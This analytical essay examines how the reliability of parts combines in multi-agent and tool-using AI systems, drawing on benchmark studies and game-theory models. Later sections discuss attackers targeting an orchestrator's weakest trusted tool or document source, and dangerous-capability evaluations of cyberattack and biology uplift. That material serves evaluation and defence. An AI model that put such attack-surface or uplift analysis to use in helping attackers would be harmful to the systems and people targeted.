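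The multi-agent systems' scores ranged from 80.8 per cent above a single agent's to 70.0 per cent below. The best result came in financial research, where an orchestrator and its sub-agents raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. This work is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. The worst came in PlanCraft, a test of crafting objects in the game Minecraft, where three agents working independently scored 0.170 and a single agent scored 0.568. The parallel formula would have predicted 0.92 if each of the three had matched the single agent's success rate. But each had a smaller share of the budget, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them to select the right one.

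| Arrangement | Average success | Error amplification | Failures relative to one agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 0.466 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, no check | 0.370 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate one another | 0.477 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator that checks sub-agents | 0.463 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Orchestrator and some debate | 0.452 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many times more wrong answers teams gave. The last column, calculated from the average success rates, shows that independent agents failed only about 18 per cent more often than one agent. Kim and colleagues put this ratio for teams at about 1.1 to 1.3.

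Their regression predicts success from the properties of the model, the task and the arrangement. Error amplification had no significant effect on its own (p = 0.66) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33), but its combination with the single agent's success rate was significant. The regression is a weak test of all three effects. The researchers used one value of error amplification per arrangement on every benchmark, so the data contain only five different values, and the arrangements differ in many other ways. The difference in average success between 0.463 and 0.370 is better evidence that a central check helps.

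The researchers emphasise a different result, that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The parallel formula also predicts smaller gains when components are already good, but never a loss, so the losses must come from coordination overhead. The evidence for this result is weaker than it first appears, because the term that measures how gains shrink was no longer significant (p = 0.105) when the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks. The less surprising finding that systems do better on tasks that a single agent does well remained significant.

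Each of those teams used a single model for all its agents. A smaller experiment, on 100 questions that require searching the web, mixed a weak model with a strong one from the same company: GPT-5 nano with GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Company | All strong | Strong orchestrator, weak sub-agents | Weak orchestrator, strong sub-agents |
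| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Google | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Anthropic | 0.32 or 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

For OpenAI and Google, using weak models in either position lowered the score by 13 to 19 points. The maximum rule is therefore wrong for these teams, but the three scores don't show which of the other rules is right. Those rules make different predictions for a team of only weak models. From OpenAI's scores, the average rule predicts 0.06 for that team, the product rule 0.12 and the minimum rule 0.19.

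Kim and colleagues report a result with Anthropic's models that appears to break the assumption that a better component never hurts, but it is too uncertain to justify choosing a weak orchestrator. According to a chart caption, the team with a weak orchestrator scored 0.42 and the all-strong team only 0.32. However, a table in the appendix puts the mixed team 0.01 below the all-strong one, which implies that the all-strong team scored 0.43. Even a true gap of 0.10 would be only about one and a half standard errors on 100 questions.

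Strong sub-agents mattered more than a strong orchestrator in all three families, by 2 to 5 points. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, and all three would have the same sign one time in four if position made no difference. The comparison is also uneven, because there are three sub-agents to upgrade and only one orchestrator.

Mixed teams did much better when the agents debated as equals and then voted than when they had an orchestrator. Two GPT-5 agents and one GPT-5 nano scored 0.56, one GPT-5 and two GPT-5 nanos scored 0.51, and three GPT-5 agents scored 0.50. Across six such mixtures, the debating teams averaged 2 points above the all-strong debating team, while mixed teams with an orchestrator averaged 12.6 points below all-strong teams with one. The models and questions were the same, so how the agents are arranged seems to determine whether the weakest-link or the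 substitution view fits. A debating team can cover for a weak member, as the substitution view predicts, but an orchestrator and the agents under it do different work, and neither replaces the other's.

Results from newer models gave some further support for substitution. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 0.45, 0.36 and 0.34 alone, and their best teams scored between 0.48 and 0.50, so the models that were weaker alone gained most from working in teams. Kim and colleagues report that their regression predicts the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, but for all three newer models it predicted the combination of orchestrator and debate, which was never the best.

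### When an added part lowers the score

Many of the parts that developers add to an agent, such as memory, are optional, unlike the necessary steps in a chain. Developers expect these parts to help or at worst do nothing. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested this by building an agent with every possible subset of five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component is a block of instructions in the model's prompt. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

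Tool use had the largest effect. The 16 subsets that included it scored between 0.142 and 0.284, and the 16 without it scored between 0 and 0.099. Its Shapley value was 0.177, or 70 per cent of the sum of the five absolute values. Planning had a value of −0.029, with a confidence interval entirely below zero, so on average it made the agent worse. The figure for tool use probably overstates what tools contribute, because the block on tools also contained the command for submitting an answer. An agent without that block lacked the normal way to finish the task, so the component was partly a necessary link in a chain.

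When Liu repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds, tool use alone averaged 0.233 and all five components together averaged 0.177 (p = 0.023). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best subset (tool use, structured reasoning and reflection) solved 43 per cent and the full set solved 24 per cent. The full set never clearly won in any setting. Comparing it with the best of the other subsets is a little unfair, however, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Tool use alone scored 0.284 in the original run, higher than its average in the repetitions.

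A regression that gives each component a fixed positive or negative effect explained 92 per cent of the variation between the 32 scores. Adding a term for every pair of components raised this only to 94 per cent, and the larger model was worse at predicting subsets left out of the fit. This suggests that the components' effects mostly add up. But Liu also found many sign changes, in which a component lowers the score of a small set and raises that of a larger one. For example, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tool use alone but raised it by 0.094 when the agent also had planning and reflection.

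Two facts help to reconcile these findings. First, the presence of tool use alone explains about 86 per cent of the variation, so a regression can fit very well even if it captures little of how the other four components interact. Second, the scores are noisy. Scores for the same subset typically varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between seeds, and identifying a sign change requires comparing four of them. Liu found that a component's gain was larger in the larger set in 56 per cent of 325 comparisons. The confidence interval includes 50 per cent, about what purely additive components with random errors would produce. None of the 20 largest reversals was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

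The repeated runs also suggest that many of the apparent interactions are noise.

| Components | Original run | Average of ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tool use, reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tool use, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tool use, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Tool use, planning, reasoning, reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 |

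In the original run, adding either reasoning or reflection to tool use lowered its score by about 0.07, but adding both lowered it by only 0.013. This was 0.126 better than the sum of their separate effects. In the ten-run averages, this surplus shrinks to 0.045. The four-component set in the sign-change example also fell from 0.254 to 0.170. Some interaction may remain, but it is much smaller than in the original run.

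Liu concludes that adding components one at a time is unreliable, and says such a search would stop at tool use on the mathematics problems. The reported scores contradict this example. Tool use alone solved 22 per cent of the problems, adding reflection raised this to 33, and adding structured reasoning raised it to 43, the best result. The puzzle with 10.9 and 10.11 is a better example of where such a search gets stuck.

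A weighted sum with some negative weights fits these results best, but none of the five rules in the table of predictions allows negative weights. Some weights may be negative because the components are instructions competing for one model's attention rather than separate parts doing separate jobs. A memory or planner that runs as its own program, with its own context, might behave differently.

The harm from unnecessary components also seems to depend on the model. The best subset scored 32 per cent above the full set with Llama's 8-billion-parameter model and 19 per cent above it with the 70-billion-parameter one, though the second gap could be chance. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model from late 2025, every subset tested scored about the same. These are only three models, and they differ in more than size, but the results suggest that tests on weak models exaggerate the harm.

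The other experiments may be similarly out of date. CapaBench used models from 2024 or earlier, and LLMSelector chose among models of the same generation. Their largest gains came from replacing a component that almost always failed, such as a solver that misread 10.9 or a small model that couldn't write formal proofs. When every available model can do each job most of the time, mixing them helps less, and a test needs many more tasks to distinguish one rule from another.

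## Which rule fits which tool-using system

The mixed teams that Kim and colleagues tested suggest that the right rule depends on how a system uses its parts as well as on how good they are. Four questions help a developer to find it:

- Must every part succeed? If so, start from the product rule. If one success is enough, start from the parallel formula. If each part contributes something useful by itself, start from the weighted average.
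- Are failures visible? A system can retry a step or call another tool only after it has noticed that something went wrong.
- Do the parts fail on the same cases? Overlap lifts a chain from the product towards the minimum, and pulls a parallel system down towards the maximum.
- Can the work be moved? If another part can take over from a weak one, the system does about as well as the replacement, minus whatever the handoff loses.

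### Six kinds of system

The table gives the usual answers for six kinds of system. A developer should check them against records of how a particular system has failed.

| System | Must every part succeed? | Are failures visible? | Do parts fail on the same cases? | Can work be moved? | Closest rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long chain of actions with silent errors | Yes | No | Sometimes, which helps | Seldom, because nobody knows which step failed | Product |
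| Parallel information gathering | Usually not | A missing result is, a wrong one may not be | Where agents use the same sources | Yes | Average |
| Generate-and-check search | One try and the checker must | Yes, with a good checker | Often, on hard problems | Yes, to more tries | Parallel for the tries, product with the checker |
| Voting models | A majority must | Disagreement is, a shared error is not | Often | Yes, to the best model | k-out-of-n, less the shared failures |
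| Orchestrator with a specialist model it cannot check | Yes, on requests it passes on | No | Unknown without tests | Only if there is another source | Product |
| System under attack | Yes, for the defender | Not reliably | The attacker looks for such cases | The attacker moves to the weak point | Minimum |

The reliability of a long chain depends mainly on the sum of its steps' failure rates. About 90 per cent of runs succeed whether one step fails 10 per cent of the time or ten steps each fail 1 per cent of the time. If hundreds of steps each contribute a little to the total, upgrading the worst one barely helps. The developer gains more from using a better model for all the steps or adding checks that expose silent errors.

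Parallel information gathering can follow three different rules, depending on what the user needs. Suppose five agents each look up the price of a houseplant remedy at a different shop, and each gets it right 80 per cent of the time. A user who wants an overview receives four right prices out of five on average, as the average rule predicts. A user who wants to be sure of finding the cheapest shop needs all five prices to be right, which happens 33 per cent of the time. A user who needs only one right price, and can phone the shops to confirm it, succeeds more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The step that combines the results is in series with the lookups, so an orchestrator that ruins one summary in ten lowers each figure by a tenth. Even so, Kim and colleagues' agent teams were best suited to work that divides in this way.

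Generate-and-check search depends on how long each check takes as well as how accurate it is. The checker that wrongly accepted 1 per cent of bad answers limited the system to 9 per cent success, however many tries it had. But even a person who checked perfectly, at ten minutes per answer, would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to check 5,000 tries. A system whose answers only people can check therefore gets few tries, so it needs a good generator.

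When models vote, disagreement is a partial warning of error, but the vote gives no warning of an error they all share. Reid and colleagues add the risk of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. Collecting every answer before any model sees the others' avoids this bias, but not the mistakes the models would make separately. As in the study of chemical hazards, the fair comparison for a vote is with the best single model.

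An orchestrator that cannot check a specialist's answer can still learn where the specialist is reliable. Suppose the disease model is right on 90 per cent of common plants and 30 per cent of rare ones, the orchestrator alone is right 60 per cent of the time on either kind, and four requests in five concern common plants. If the orchestrator sends every photograph to the disease model, 78 per cent of the answers are right, compared with 84 per cent if it sends only the common plants and diagnoses the rare ones itself. The orchestrator has to recognise a rare plant, which is easier than diagnosing one, and the developer needs test cases with known answers to measure both rates. The measurements go out of date whenever the specialist's owner releases a new version.

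### When an opponent picks the weak point

Suppose a building has ten doors. Nine stop 99 break-in attempts out of 100, and one stops only 50. A burglar who picks a door at random gets in 5.9 per cent of the time, as the average rule predicts. A burglar who knows about the weak door gets in 50 per cent of the time, as the minimum rule predicts. One who tries every door once gets in 54 per cent of the time, as the product rule predicts. A weak part that the system seldom uses causes little accidental harm, but an attacker can use it every time. In a tool-using AI system, the doors include every tool and document source whose output the orchestrator trusts.

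In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed how much effort people make in the weakest-link case. *Flooding and weak link game* (2012) retells his story of Anarchia, a circular island where each owner builds a dyke along their own land. If one owner builds a low dyke, the whole island floods. Hirshleifer contrasted this with the "best-shot" case, in which only the greatest effort counts.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the analysis to computer systems that several people maintain. Like Hirshleifer, he also considers the case in which efforts add up. He illustrates all three cases with the defence of a city, whose safety may depend on the total work that builders put into one wall, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or on the height of the highest of several walls.

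In Varian's model, each party weighs the value v it gets from a working system against the cost c of a unit of effort. Suppose x units of effort leave a failure probability of e^(−x). A party acting alone adds effort until the failure probability falls to c/v, which might be 0.01 for a bank and 0.10 for a small software supplier. If their efforts add up, the bank does all the work and the system fails 1 per cent of the time. If the lower of the two efforts determines the failure rate, the supplier stops at 10 per cent, and the bank has no reason to go further because its extra effort would be wasted.

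The outcome could be worse than 10 per cent, because each party only matches what it expects from the other, and both may expect little. Varian shows that they reach the best of the possible outcomes if one party moves first and the other can see what it did. Real systems may be less extreme. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats Hirshleifer's two cases as the ends of a wider family, much as the minimum and maximum are the ends of the CES family. "Weaker-link" systems, which lie between the extremes, have only one equilibrium.

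Varian finds that as a system gains more parties with differing costs, it becomes more reliable if efforts add up and less reliable if reliability depends on the lowest effort. For example, if one supplier in ten is careless, an orchestrator that uses one supplier's tool has a 10 per cent chance of depending on a careless supplier. An orchestrator that uses tools from ten suppliers has a 65 per cent chance of depending on at least one.

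Varian also works out which legal rules would lead the parties to make the right amount of effort. Strict liability, under which one party compensates the other for any failure, doesn't work in general for a weakest-link system. A party that always receives full compensation has no reason to make an effort, and the system needs effort from everyone. A negligence rule can work, because a court sets a standard of care and a party that falls below it pays for the failure. By this argument, a security standard for every company that supplies tools to an AI system would work better than making the orchestrator's developer pay for every failure.

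### When the parts keep improving

Many tools are themselves AI models, so their quality changes from one release to the next. Suppose that an orchestrator's failure rate starts at 0.4 and halves every 4 months, while its tool's failure rate starts at 0.1 and halves every 24 months. These rates are illustrative, not measurements. After t months the failure rates are

f₁ = 0.4 × 2^(−t/4) for the orchestrator and f₂ = 0.1 × 2^(−t/24) for the tool.

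The table shows the success rate that each rule forecasts.

| Rule | Start | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 0.540 | 0.883 | 0.944 | 0.964 |
| Minimum | 0.600 | 0.929 | 0.950 | 0.965 |
| Average | 0.750 | 0.940 | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| Maximum | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Parallel | 0.960 | 0.996 | 0.9997 | 0.99997 |

Under the product rule, the orchestrator is the binding component until about month 9.6, when both parts fail 7.6 per cent of the time. After that, an extra point of quality is worth more in the tool. But the orchestrator still supplies most of the system's progress until about month 22, because its failure rate halves six times as often. A developer choosing what to upgrade therefore needs to know which part is worse, while a forecaster also needs to know how fast each part is improving.

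Extrapolating from the first year overstates later improvement. The system's failure rate falls from 46 to 12 per cent in that year. At the same pace it would reach 3 per cent after two years and less than 1 per cent after three, but the product rule gives 5.6 and 3.6 per cent. In the long run the system improves only as fast as the tool, whose failure rate halves every two years.

If either part can do the whole job, their failure rates multiply, so the system's failure rate halves every 3.4 months, faster than that of either part. This assumes that the parts fail independently, which becomes a stronger assumption as they improve. If one request in 100 defeats both parts for a shared reason that never goes away, the success rate can't pass 99 per cent, and the forecast of 99.6 per cent is too high.

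The orchestrator might also learn to do the tool's job. Suppose it does that job as reliably as its own, with independent failures, and takes it over once it is more reliable than the tool. The system then succeeds 90 per cent of the time after 12 months and 98.8 per cent after 24, compared with 88 and 94 per cent if the tool keeps the job. Two forecasters who agree about every component's reliability can therefore disagree about the system's if only one of them expects the orchestrator to take over the tool's job.

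A forecast also needs a realistic view of which components improve slowly. Jones points out that although computers calculate extremely fast, people must still decide which calculation to run or which hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds land, natural resources, and the pace of organisational and political change, none of which improves when a new model is released.

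*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests how well AI agents decide what to test next, using 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the records that existed at the time and had to commit to a next step. Its answer was scored on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. Agents using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, and the worst of the five agents met 18 per cent.

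The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, so the same model can be a strong component for interpreting results and a weak one for choosing the next experiment. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed. A researcher who can supply the hint may therefore make up for the weakness, which may not last long. The benchmark is small, each agent attempted each task only once, and an agent may have lost marks for proposing a different but equally sensible experiment.

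### Judging dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments test whether AI models could help someone attack computer networks or make biological weapons. In these tests, the weakest-link rule has to be applied to the whole system, which includes the person using the model and whatever other help that person has. If a model fails at one step that the harm requires, evaluators can conclude that it is safe only if nothing else in the system can do that step and more attempts would not get past it. Reid and colleagues warn that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection, and models that evaluators judge safe one at a time may likewise be more capable together.

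*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind identifies the bottlenecks in a cyberattack, the stages that are hardest for attackers. The framework divides an attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's final goal. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and then chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware. They identified the bottlenecks using data on past breaches and experts' estimates of cost.

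Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges that need cyberattack skills. It solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It did best on avoiding detection, with a success rate of 40 per cent, and worst on exploiting vulnerabilities, with about 6 per cent. They judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That judgement is now out of date, because by 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had reported complete runs of its 32-step simulated attack.

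Rodriguez and colleagues found that models in 2025 mainly made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale. Their method has held up better than that result, because it measures how much AI reduces the work at each stage and not only whether AI can do it. The work adds up across stages, so an improvement outside the bottleneck counts too. If an attack takes 100 days of work, 60 of them at the bottleneck, cutting the bottleneck by nine tenths brings the total down to 46 days. Halving all the other work instead brings it down to 80 days, although the minimum rule would count this as no progress.

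A gradual fall in an attacker's costs can suddenly reverse the outcome of a contest. In Varian's model, the chance that a system fails depends on the attacker's effort minus the defender's. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the attacker keeps going and the defender has to make its greatest possible effort. Suppose the ratios are 0.05 for the defender and 0.08 for the attacker. The attacker still gives up if a tool cuts its costs by a quarter, which lowers its ratio to 0.06, but keeps going if the tool halves them, which lowers it to 0.04. An evaluator who finds that a model helps attackers only slightly would also need to know how close their ratio was to the defender's.

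An attack fails if any necessary stage fails. This is why the missing-step argument reassures evaluators and why the bottleneck analysis helps defenders, who can stop an attack by reliably blocking one such stage. Attackers can choose another route, however, so the framework covers several types of attack.

The best experimental evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models without their safety classifiers. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77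 people with language models, 4 completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

The participants with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

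Under the product rule, if each of the three core tasks became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become 2.9 times as likely to succeed, and about 19 per cent of the assisted group would have finished it. The trial found no sign of this, and 2.9 lies just outside the range that its main result allows (0.24 to 2.62). One possible reason is that the few people able to do the hardest task could already do the easier ones without help, so the help with those tasks went to people who would fail the sequence anyway.

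Nine completions are too few to conclude much more. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the assisted group would finish, so the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and better tools may help more. The trial was also easier than reality in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one workflow.

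The weak part in the trial may have been practical skill, which text conveys poorly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The weak part may also have been the advice, since the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues think beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. An orchestrator has the same problem when it calls a specialist whose answers it cannot check.

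The user can also be the weak part. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports on tasks done entirely at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, but the models alone often did better than the beginners using them. The substitution view fits these tasks well because the model could do the whole job, but it fits laboratory work less well because somebody still had to handle the cells.

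Forecasts depend on which part was weakest in the laboratory. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the participants' conversations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. They also found that advice became more accurate between the models of mid-2025 and those of 2026. If bad advice held people back, the barrier is shrinking with each release, like the orchestrator's failure rate in the forecast above, which fell from 40 to 5 per cent in a year. If lack of practical skill held them back, the barrier may last much longer. An evaluator who relies on a missing step should therefore say who or what else could supply it, and test again when new models come out.

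Jones argues that weak links may speed up the risks of AI, because an attacker needs to break only one link in the target's chain. The attacker's own chain can still be long and unreliable, which is the basis of the missing-step argument, but each new target gives the attacker another chance. If an attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time, 300 independent attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. That chance would be lower if a failed attempt alerted the other targets, so the result again depends on whether failures are visible, in this case to the defenders.
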